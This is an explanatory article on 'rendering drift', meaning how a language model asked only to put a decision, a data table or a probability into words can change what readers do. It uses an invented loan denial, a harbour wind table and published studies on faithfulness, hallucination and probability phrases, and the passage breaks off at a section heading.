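# How a language model can distort a decision it was only asked to put into words

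## The decision, the text and the reader

Many organisations now handle decisions in two steps. First, a rule set, a statistical model or a member of staff decides the outcome, such as denying a loan, admitting a student or giving an essay 62 points. Then a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the letter or report that tells the person the outcome. This division is appealing because rules give the same answer every time and leave a record that an auditor can check, but their output is only a code or a row in a table. A language model can turn that output into fluent prose for a particular person, but it might apply the rules wrongly if it made the decision itself.

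*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of hybrid AI designs, uses the name "Model as Translator" for an arrangement in which rules make a decision and a language model puts it into words. In its example, a small university admissions program, an applicant named Nora asks whether she has a place on a master's programme. The rules determine the answer, and the program tells the language model to put it into one friendly sentence. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a similar split for formal argument, in which a symbolic engine computes which conclusions stand and a language model relates the result to the facts of the case. The language model decides nothing in either system, but that leaves open whether its wording can change the decision's effect once somebody has read it.

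### Verdict, renderer, reader

A *verdict*, v, is the decision, score or judgment that exists before the language model writes anything. A *renderer* is a language model whose only task is to put v into words. It produces a text, t. A reader takes in t and then does something, and that action is a:

v → t → a

The link from verdict to text and the link from text to reader can fail separately. A study that compares a thousand generated letters with the records behind them tests only the first link, since it involves no readers. Showing people letters written by the researchers tests the second, but doesn't measure how often a language model would write such letters. Researchers need evidence on both links to show that a language model's wording changed what happened to somebody.

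There are three things to ask about any rendered text:

- *The verdict question.* Does t state v correctly?
- *The reasons question.* Does t give the true reasons for v, and does it present v as exactly as firm as it is?
- *The action question.* Does the reader do what v warrants, meaning what a sensible person would do who knew the verdict, the reasons and how firm it was?

Software can check the verdict question fairly easily. In the admissions program, the host (the program that calls the model) records whether the reply contains the decision word, and the rules reject a reply without it. Handschuh and colleagues point out that this check can fail because "not admitted" contains "admitted", so a rejection sent to a successful applicant would pass. They fix this by asking the model to put the decision word in a separate field and checking that the field matches exactly. The reasons question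 and the action question need other methods.

### One denial in five wordings

In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan of 12,000 dollars to buy a car. Her lender tests income, past payments, debt payments as a share of income, and time in the present job, and it rejects anyone who fails any one test. She passes on income and past payments. But the new loan would bring her debt payments to 46 percent of her income, above the lender's limit of 40 percent, and she has been in her job for 7 months, less than the minimum of 12. The lender does not reopen its decisions, but anyone may apply again.

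To judge a rendered text one needs something to hold it against. A *plain baseline* is a fixed, agreed sentence that states the verdict. Here it could be:

> We have denied your application for a loan of 12,000 dollars because your debt payments would take 46 percent of your income (our limit is 40) and because you have been in your present job for 7 months (our minimum is 12).

After reading this, she would probably try another lender, or put off buying the car for at least five months while she pays down her debts. Either would be a reasonable response to the verdict.

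Now suppose that the renderer softens the tone:

> Thank you for telling us about your plans! We have denied your application for now because your debt payments and your time in your job are just outside our usual range. You are very close, and we would love to hear from you again soon.

The text still includes the denial and both reasons, but it omits the size of the gap, and "very close" is a poor description of somebody who is six percentage points and five months short. She would probably apply again next month and put off asking other lenders. Some of the effect comes from *framing*, which means presenting the same facts so that a different side stands out. A renderer can do this without writing anything false. For example, "you met two of our four requirements" and "you failed two of our four requirements" describe the same result.

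In another version the renderer keeps the baseline word for word and adds a sentence at the end:

> An automated system made this assessment, and it may not reflect your full circumstances.

This is a *caveat*, an added sentence that limits, qualifies or comments on the verdict. The word "may" in it is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Every statement in the letter is true, and the letter gives both reasons with their figures. But she might still ring the lender, collect her payslips and wait for a review that the lender does not offer. Of the four altered letters, this is the clearest case of a text that passes the verdict question but fails the action question. If the lender had offered reviews, the same sentence would have helped her, so the wording alone does not determine whether a caveat distorts the decision.

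The renderer could also give a wrong reason:

> We have denied your application because of late payments in your credit history.

She passed that test, but she would probably still order her credit report, search it for late payments and perhaps dispute an entry or two, while overlooking her debts and her time in the job, the reasons her application failed.

Or it could give a reason that is true but partial:

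> We have denied your application because your debt payments would take 46 percent of your income, and our limit is 40.

Here she would know what to do. Suppose she pays off a credit card in two months, gets under the limit and applies again. The lender denies her a second time, because 9 months in a job is still less than the required 12. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a public-housing application with the same structure, in which a family has assets above the limit and also owns a home. Such a letter doesn't give the applicant recourse, which is a change the person can make that would turn the denial into an approval.

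All four altered letters contain the word "denied", so a check for that word would accept them all. The applicant's reaction to each letter is a plausible guess. Some people would ignore the caveat, and others would never apply again after any of the letters. Only experiments with readers can show how common each reaction is.

### What lending law fixes and what it leaves open

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a United States federal regulator of consumer lending. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* allows a lender to use "any words or phrases that describe the action taken" in such letters. The rules on reasons are stricter: the lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be specific and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The letter about late payments would break this rule. The letter that leaves out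 the job would also break it, because her short time in the job was enough by itself to deny her.

The softened letter and the letter with the caveat would probably comply with the rules. Both name the true factors, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". So the rules cover the verdict question and most of the reasons question, but hardly cover the tone of the letter or what the applicant does next.

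The official samples also don't agree on one neutral wording. One model letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reads "We regret that we are unable to approve your request", and another adds "at this time", which suggests that the lender might approve a later request. A plain baseline is therefore a convention, and anyone comparing letters with it should choose its wording before reading them.

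### Drift, reversal and faithfulness

*Rendering drift*, a working term and not an established one, is the difference between what readers conclude or do after the rendered text and after the plain baseline for the same verdict. For a single action a, with t₀ as the baseline, one can write it as

drift(a) = P(a | t) − P(a | t₀)

where P(a | t) is the share of readers who take action a after reading t. To put invented numbers on it: if 60 of 100 applicants try another lender within a month of reading the baseline, and 35 of 100 do so after the softened letter, the drift for that action is −25 percentage points. For a different action, such as ringing the lender, the same letter may show no drift at all.

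Drift is not always harmful. Readers can misunderstand a plain sentence, and a renderer that explained what "debt payments as a share of income" means might lead more of them to a sensible next step. Drift, as defined here, means only that the wording changed something. Any harm depends on whether the change moved readers towards or away from what the verdict warrants.

The extreme case is *reversal in effect*, in which readers act as if the decision had gone the other way. A loan applicant, for example, might read the softened letter and sign the contract for the car, expecting the money to arrive. None of the four letters seems likely to have this effect on many people, but a long, warm letter with the denial buried in the middle might.

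*Faithfulness* is agreement between a text and the data, verdict or reasons it is supposed to express. Researchers who study explanations of automated decisions often use the word more narrowly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. A text can be faithful in the first sense but not the second if the reasons are already wrong when they reach the renderer. For example, some lenders' software might list its reasons using feature attribution, which assigns each input a signed number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. If that list is faulty, a renderer can express it faithfully and still give the applicant a false account of the denial. Both senses concern only how well the text matches what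 it is meant to represent, so a high score does not answer the action question.

### How a language model writes from a prompt

A language model starts from a *prompt*, a text that holds the instructions and any data the system supplies. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks a token and appends it, and the process repeats until the letter is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous body of human writing and then, usually, on examples and ratings that favour helpful and polite answers. The verdict is only a few more tokens in the prompt. It makes the word "denied" very probable but doesn't guarantee it, and no step compares the finished letter with the verdict unless a developer adds one. The model tends to fill whatever the prompt leaves open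 with what usually appears in texts of that kind, so it can add the thanks, regret and invitation to apply again that denial letters usually contain. It can also drop content, since an instruction to write one friendly sentence leaves little room for several reasons. And it adjusts content when it turns a bare entry such as "length of employment" into "your time in your job is a little short", which adds a direction and a degree that the entry didn't contain.

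*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter of this kind, which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a rejected application for 5,096 Deutsche Mark over 48 months. The letter first explains that the application was denied because the estimated risk was 70 percent, against a threshold of 25 percent. It then describes the repayment period as "dramatically longer" than the average among approved applicants. "On a more positive note", it adds, the credit history worked in the applicant's favour. It ends by advising the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months, and perhaps a smaller one. An applicant could easily read this advice as close to a promise of approval, but the figures in the letter do not show whether an 18-month loan would bring the risk below 25 percent.

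### Two subjects that look similar

Research on language models that explain their own decisions uses much of the same vocabulary. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In their example, a model gives different answers when assessing two patients for heart disease whose profiles differ only in age, so a faithful explanation ought to mention age. The problem is that the same model makes the decision and explains it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision. That cannot happen to the woman with the car loan, because the lender's rules decided her case before the renderer started, and anyone with access to the record can look up the true reasons. Herrewijnen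 and colleagues also discuss models that put the output of another explanation method into words, which is much closer to the renderer's job. They warn that these models can over-interpret the output, omit parts of it or invent causes.

The other subject is the model whose decision changes because someone reworded the question. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) has language models judge Korean support dialogues by the same rule, written once in Korean and once in English. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on the same input when the question is affirmative and when it is negated. In this work the wording comes before the verdict and helps to produce it, whereas a renderer's wording comes after the decision.

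A quick way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the system without the language model. The loan denial would still exist as an entry in the lender's database, but the heart-disease assessment and the judgments of the support dialogues would not exist. Some systems use the same language model to make the decision in one call and write the letter in a second. The scheme still applies if the system stores the decision after the first call and the second call cannot change it.

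## Tables turned into reports

Programs were writing weather forecasts and match reports from tables of figures long before chatbots. Researchers call this *data-to-text generation*. It is the simplest setting for testing whether a system changes information when putting it into words, because the table holds every fact the text should contain and anyone can compare the two. Nearly all the evidence covers the step from data to text, since researchers who count errors in these reports rarely study what readers did with them.

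### What to say and how to say it

Older systems worked in stages, which *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) lists as content selection, sentence planning and surface realisation. The program picks the facts to mention, groups them into sentences, and then supplies the words and grammar. A weather program, for instance, might start from hourly wind speeds. One rule keeps the first speed and any later speed that differs from it by 5 knots or more, another joins two of the kept speeds into one sentence, and another writes "increasing" for a rise. The program then produces "Wind 12 knots, increasing to 24 by early afternoon", and an engineer can trace every word to a rule.

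Fixed rules for wording could also help readers. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Aberdeen built SumTime-Mousam, a program that wrote marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs. They had noticed that human forecasters meant different things by the same words. "By evening" could mean six o'clock to one forecaster and midnight to another. The program used its words consistently, and forecast users who compared its texts with human ones tended to prefer the program's, partly for their word choice.

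In the older kind of program, an engineer who found the afternoon wind missing could check the list of selected facts to see which stage had dropped it. A language model combines those stages, going from table to prose in one run of word predictions, and leaves no such list. It also has no fixed rule for how many knots the wind must gain to be described as "increasing sharply". Balloccu and Kasner (2024), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Practical LLM-assisted Data-to-Text Generation*, note that commercial systems traditionally used handwritten rules or templates, while neural systems stayed in research because their output contained made-up facts.

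A *hallucination* is content that the data do not support. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) had six experts look for hallucinations in texts that three systems had written from the same 100 short sets of facts. They found major hallucinations in 40 percent of the texts from BART, an older neural model, in 5 percent of those from Llama 3.3, and in none from a rule-based program whose code language models had written. Llama and the rule-based program each left something out in 6 percent of texts. The program was also about as fluent as Llama, as the experts marked 19 percent of its texts as awkward and 22 percent of Llama's. But rules work best on short, regular inputs, and a long table that could be reported in many ways would be a harder test.

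### Four kinds of error

Suppose a harbour has a rule that small boats must stay in when the wind is above 20 knots. For one Saturday its program holds this (invented) table, in which the last column is the verdict:

| Period | Wind | Waves | Small boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 12 knots | 0.5 m | may sail |
| Afternoon | 24 knots | 1.8 m | stay in harbour |
| Evening | 16 knots | 1.0 m | may sail |

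A renderer can go wrong in four main ways:

| Error | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The afternoon wind will be 24 knots. | The afternoon wind will be 14 knots. |
| Unsupported addition | Waves will reach 1.8 metres in the afternoon. | Waves will reach 1.8 metres in the afternoon but ease by three o'clock. |
| Omission | Small boats may sail in the morning and evening but must stay in harbour in the afternoon. | Small boats may sail in the morning and evening. |
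| Wrong relation or comparison | The wind will be stronger in the afternoon than in the evening. | The wind will be stronger in the evening than in the afternoon. |

Any of the four errors could put a sailor on the water at the wrong time, but none of them always would. The wrong wind speed matters because 14 is on the other side of the 20-knot limit. If the renderer had written 26, the sentence would be just as false, but nobody would sail differently. The omission is the opposite case, because every word of the sentence is true but a sailor who sets out at eleven for a long day could still be caught outside. An error matters when it crosses a threshold the reader acts on, and its size is a poor guide to whether it does.

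Additions are easy to underrate because they are often plausible. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient record that lists pneumonia as the diagnosis and "antibiotics" as the treatment. A text might say that the patient is taking amoxicillin, which is a common antibiotic for pneumonia, but the record doesn't name a specific drug. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a nurse who knew that the patient was allergic to penicillin would react very differently to the two versions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates such *extrinsic* hallucinations, which go beyond the input, from *intrinsic* ones, which contradict it, such as a team's win-loss record given as 18–4 when the table lists five losses.

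Language models can also produce a wrong value by "correcting" the table. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, with some of the facts deliberately falsified. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct historical date, even though it had been instructed to use only the input. A lender would not want a model to change a correct but surprising record in this way. Such changes seem to be rare, however, since falsified inputs lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

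Wrong relations are harder to catch, because every name and number in the sentence may come from the table. Eida and colleagues asked four open models to write statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no" about 100 invented tables of 15 rows each. The statements from Llama 3.1 8B referred only to things in the tables, but just 48.7 percent of them were true, compared with 93.8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Each model also wrote the code that checked its own statements, and that code was sometimes wrong. When people checked a sample of 30 tables per model, they accepted 56 percent of the smaller model's statements and 96.5 percent of the larger one's. These models had to work out new facts, whereas a renderer usually only has to repeat given ones. But a renderer makes the same error if its letter tells the car-loan applicant that she met "most" of the lender's four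 requirements when she met two.

### Checking a text against its table

The oldest automatic check compares the output with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same table. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then the shares of its two-word, three-word and four-word runs (p₂, p₃ and p₄), and combines them:

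BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here b is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, which lowers it. Take the reference "Small boats should stay in harbour in the afternoon". An output that replaces "afternoon" with "evening" matches 8 of 9 words, 7 of 8 two-word runs, 6 of 7 three-word runs and 5 of 6 four-word runs. The product is 5/9, so BLEU is 0.86, or 86 on the usual scale of 100. "This afternoon, keep small craft in port" gives the right advice but shares no two-word run with the reference, so it scores 0. Software normally computes BLEU over many sentences at once, which hides such extremes without removing their cause. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that overlap scores weigh all words equally, although a few carry most of the meaning.

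Entailment checks dispense with the reference. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced a version that works in both directions:

1. Simple templates turn each table entry into a sentence, such as "The afternoon wind is 24 knots."
2. A model trained on pairs of sentences estimates how likely it is that one text entails another.
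3. The software asks whether the table sentences entail the output. If they don't, the output probably contains a wrong value, a wrong comparison or an addition.
4. It then asks whether the output entails each table sentence. Any that it does not entail is probably an omission.

"Small boats may sail in the morning and evening" passes step 3 but fails step 4, because it doesn't entail that boats must stay in harbour in the afternoon. But step 4 would also flag the missing wave heights, because it treats all omissions alike unless a developer marks which entries the text must contain. For a decision letter, those would be the verdict and its reasons. Varied wording also makes checking harder. In the 2020 study, a script that looks for fixed patterns was 99.5 percent accurate on an older program's outputs and less than 90 percent accurate on sentences people had written.

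The remaining option is to have people check the text against the data. For *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023), two experts marked the words that contradicted the input, the words that nothing in the input supported, and the input facts that the text had left out. This is slow, and it works better for some errors than for others. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), three people labeled 240 texts. Their agreement on incorrect facts was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, but their agreement on whether a text was misleading was much lower. "Misleading" is the label closest to rendering drift, so people may miss drift even when they compare the text carefully with the data.

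### Better overlap, weaker support

A generated text can become more like what a person wrote while becoming less faithful to the table. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) measured both in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, using tables from Wikipedia. They mainly studied LLaDA, a *diffusion* language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, whereas most language models write from left to right. They compared plain LLaDA with a version they had trained further on 5,000 tables and the human-written sentences that went with them, and they varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Entailment is the average probability, as estimated by a separate model, that the table supports the output.

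| Version of LLaDA | Examples in prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 |
| Plain | 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 |
| Plain | 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 |
| Further trained | 0 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| Further trained | 1 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| Further trained | 5 | 23.91 | 0.527 |

With one example, the further-trained version had the best BLEU score in the study but far lower entailment than the plain model. With five examples, the two versions were about equally well supported, so the extra training did not always do harm. Its gain in BLEU was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the versions sentence by sentence. Examples had a more striking effect on the plain model, where a single one nearly doubled BLEU and lowered entailment from 0.781 to 0.623. People judged 47 percent of the plain model's outputs to be faithful and 27 percent of the further-trained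 version's, but they marked only 30 outputs from each.

Models probably add unsupported details partly because the human-written reference sentences do. One table gave a year, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, but no performer. The reference named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, so its writer must have known this from another source. A model trained on such pairs learns to supply a name even when the table doesn't contain one. Plain LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played Evelyn, and the further-trained version wrote Colin Hanks. An organisation that trained its renderer on old decision letters would run the same risk, since caseworkers often include details that were never in the record.

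Learning to imitate professional style need not make a model less faithful to its data. In *AFDBench* (2026), a test in which language models write forecast discussions for the US National Weather Service, further training nearly doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's score for professional style, from 0.318 to 0.619, and raised its score for fidelity to the weather data from 0.881 to 0.940. Besides copying human texts, the training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

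### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025) gave their study a title that is easy to misread: *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*. The curve runs down. They fitted the rate of inconsistency to

F(x) = C × e^(βx) + D

where x is the model's size (its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it), D is the level that remains however large the model gets, and β is negative. Where the curve fitted well, β lay between −1.8 and −0.6. If x is in billions of parameters, the part of the error above D halves with every 0.4 to 1.2 billion parameters added, and at 4 billion less than a tenth of it is left. The researchers accordingly describe a rapid fall up to about 3 or 4 billion parameters and little change after that.

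They tested Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, three model families from 2022 and 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, after training each model further on the task. They used only automatic scores to evaluate the output. On two collections of restaurant and video-game descriptions, inconsistency rose with model size when the software always used the most likely wording. They therefore found the plateau in older models given fairly short inputs, and newer results only partly match it.

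Kochelka and colleagues tested models from 1.7 to 122 billion parameters and had a language model score the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5. In English, scores rose only slightly with model size, averaging 4.70 for the small models, 4.94 for the medium ones and 4.97 for the large ones. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, the averages were 1.43, 4.29 and 4.85. When the task is hard, faithfulness seems to keep improving up to larger model sizes.

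Song and colleagues found something similar with real data from five sources. These are the average numbers of errors per text, as counted by another language model:

| Model | Short facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
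| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

Errors on weather, where the model has to condense a long input, were still falling as models grew to 32 billion parameters. But on short facts, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one. Training can matter more than size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on texts by a larger, specially trained model made only 0.10 errors per text on short facts and 0.03 on ice hockey.

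Newer models appear to make fewer errors on the same collection of data. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) built it from freshly downloaded records, so that models could not have seen the texts in training, and found at least one error in more than 80 percent of the outputs of Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors per short description, so at most 12 percent of those descriptions were faulty. For its weather reports the limit is 76 percent, which is much less reassuring, although GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer a leading model. Using fresh data may matter less than it seems. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) found that texts about recent tables were clearly worse by automatic scores, but not to human evaluators.

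A decision letter is more like the short facts than the weather data, because it has one verdict, a few reasons and perhaps some figures. On inputs of that length, the large models in the Czech and Slovak study left out a fact in 0.3 to 0.5 percent of texts and stated a wrong relation in 0.7 to 1.3 percent. If those rates carried over to a lender that sends 100,000 denials a year, 300 to 500 applicants would get a letter that left out a fact, and 700 to 1,300 would get one that connected the right facts in the wrong way.

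## Probabilities turned into words

A verdict can also be a single number. A flood model might put the chance of a flood next year at 72 percent and pass that figure to a renderer, which has to explain it to a town council. The renderer could copy the figure, but Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, notes that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, because words feel more natural and exact figures can suggest more precision than there is. A renderer that follows this habit has to choose between "likely", "very likely" and "probable", and software can't check the choice by looking for the same word in the record.

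### What readers take "likely" to mean

Human writers have the same difficulty, because readers attach different numbers to the same word. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of their answers. The median for "likely" was 75 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers ran from 60 to 85. Respondents disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which had a range from 25 to 80 and a median of 60, although its official meaning in the United Kingdom is 40 to 50 percent. Most respondents were well-educated native English speakers, so the general public may disagree even more.

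An organisation can try to fix the meanings in advance. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
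| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97 percent chance is both "very likely" and "likely". An author who calls it "likely" has kept to the scale, but many readers will think of something near 75 percent. Other bodies use different ranges. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 percent at NATO.

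Readers may not apply a scale even when it is published. Budescu and his co-workers showed eight sentences from IPCC reports to almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the statements to mean something closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority put one "very likely" statement at around 70 percent. In the Australian and British samples, only 26 percent of answers agreed with the IPCC's ranges. Readers did better when the range appeared beside the phrase each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The study is evidence of how readers interpret such phrases, though people, not a language model, wrote all the sentences.

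The IPCC also has a five-step scale for *confidence*, from "very low" to "very high". It describes how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Somebody can be very confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and much less confident that a new political party has a 50 percent chance of winning a seat. A renderer that describes a prediction may therefore have to get two phrases right, one for the probability and one for the confidence in it.

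### How models use the same words

Language models learn probability words from human writing and rank them in roughly the same order as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 of these phrases from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the other phrases. The gap was widest for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

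They also tested each model's consistency by giving it a number, asking for a phrase, and then asking in a separate request what number that phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.4's answer was 5 points from the starting number. Llama 3 8B's was 28 points away, which is worse than the 25 points expected from a model that always answered 50.

### One hundred simulated predictions

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested a task much closer to a renderer's job. Each simulated prediction was a list of 100 probabilities, like those a statistical model produces when run many times on the same case. Software drew them from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1, with two settings. The first, m, is the peak of the curve and represents the predicted likelihood. It took ten values from 0.05 to 0.95. The second, k, controls how tightly the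 probabilities cluster around the peak, much as the number of past cases behind a prediction would. It took ten values from 50 to 950. Pairing each m with each k gave 100 predictions.

The prompt described a situation and listed the numbers, for example "0.08, 0.06, 0.12, ...". The six situations were floods, a patient's cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug, a bet, restaurant recommendations, and sightings of the northern lights. For likelihood, the language model had to choose one of the seven phrases in the IPCC scale. For uncertainty, it had seven options: completely, highly, considerably or somewhat uncertain, or somewhat, highly or completely certain. Nine models answered every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

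The *consistency score* is the share of pairs that match among the ten answers to the same prompt. If nine answers are "likely" and one is "very likely", 36 of the 45 pairs match, so the score is 0.80.

The *calibration score* measures whether the phrases get stronger as the numbers rise. It covers every pair of predictions that received different phrases. A pair earns 1 point if the stronger phrase went to the higher number, half a point if the numbers are equal, and nothing otherwise. The total is divided by the number of pairs and then multiplied by a penalty for unused phrases:

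calibration = (points / pairs) × log(g) / log(7)

where g is the number of different phrases that the model used. Suppose that three invented models each describe three predictions:

| Model | 25% | 55% | 85% | Pairs in order | Before penalty | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlikely | likely | very likely | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| B | unlikely | very likely | likely | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
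| C | exceptionally unlikely | very unlikely | unlikely | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Model C scores as well as model A, even though it describes an 85 percent chance as "unlikely", because the score depends only on order. The penalty is heavy in this example because three predictions are too few to use all seven phrases. In the study, each score covered 100 predictions, so a model could use all seven.

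These are the average scores:

| Model | Likelihood calibration | Uncertainty calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
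| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on likelihood, and it gave the same answer to the same prompt every time. It was equally consistent on uncertainty but scored only 0.37. No model used all seven uncertainty phrases. The models mostly used moderate ones, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however tightly the numbers clustered. The situation changed most models' scores, though hardly GPT-5.4's, and the changes followed no regular pattern. High stakes, for instance, didn't reliably make the wording better or worse.

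The researchers repeated the test with the exact values of m and k in the prompt, in case the models had struggled to summarise 100 raw numbers. No model improved, and GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in choosing the words, not the arithmetic.

### Are the models really that bad at uncertainty?

A second measure supports the likelihood result for GPT-5.4. The calibration score measures only order, so the researchers also compared each choice with the midpoint of the phrase's published range. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, while the errors reported for other models ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only 0.01. The results of Petridis and colleagues suggest that models would understate it, because if a model attaches a higher number to "unlikely" than people do, its readers should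 infer too low a probability. The two studies used different standards of comparison, so it is still unclear whether a renderer is more likely to overstate or understate likelihood.

The uncertainty scores are harder to interpret. A model that used only two of the seven phrases, always in the right order, could not score above 0.36, whereas one that picked at random from all seven would average about 0.5. GPT-5.4's score of 0.37 is therefore partly due to its narrow vocabulary and doesn't mean that it put most predictions in the wrong order. The narrow vocabulary still loses information, because two or three phrases cannot distinguish ten levels of certainty.

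k is also an imperfect measure of certainty, because a prediction with a higher k can have a wider spread. A prediction with its peak at 5 percent and a k of 50 has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3.5 percentage points. With the peak at 55 percent and a k of 150, the standard deviation is 4.0 points. A model that called the 5 percent prediction more certain would be right about the spread of the numbers in its prompt, but it would lose a point because that prediction has the lower k. When the researchers replaced k with the variance, the square of the standard deviation, Qwen3 32B's score rose to 0.54 and GPT-5.4's rose to 0.57, still far below GPT-5.4's 0.96 for likelihood.

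The least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 points. Few forecasters would call such a prediction "completely uncertain", so a model that never chose that phrase may have been sensible. There is also no agreed scale for how certain a k of 450 is, which may be one reason why supplying the figure did not help. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues allow that some of the moderate wording may be appropriate caution. Scores also depended on the list of phrases. When they cut each list to five, which removed "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", no model scored above 0.24 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4's score on likelihood fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

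A renderer writing a letter, rather than choosing from a list, could write "about 72 percent" and avoid the problem, or it could leave out the uncertainty altogether. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), which found that chatbots were less likely to give a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A patient with a frightening diagnosis might therefore get less information than one with a mild complaint.

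### Right likelihood, wrong confidence

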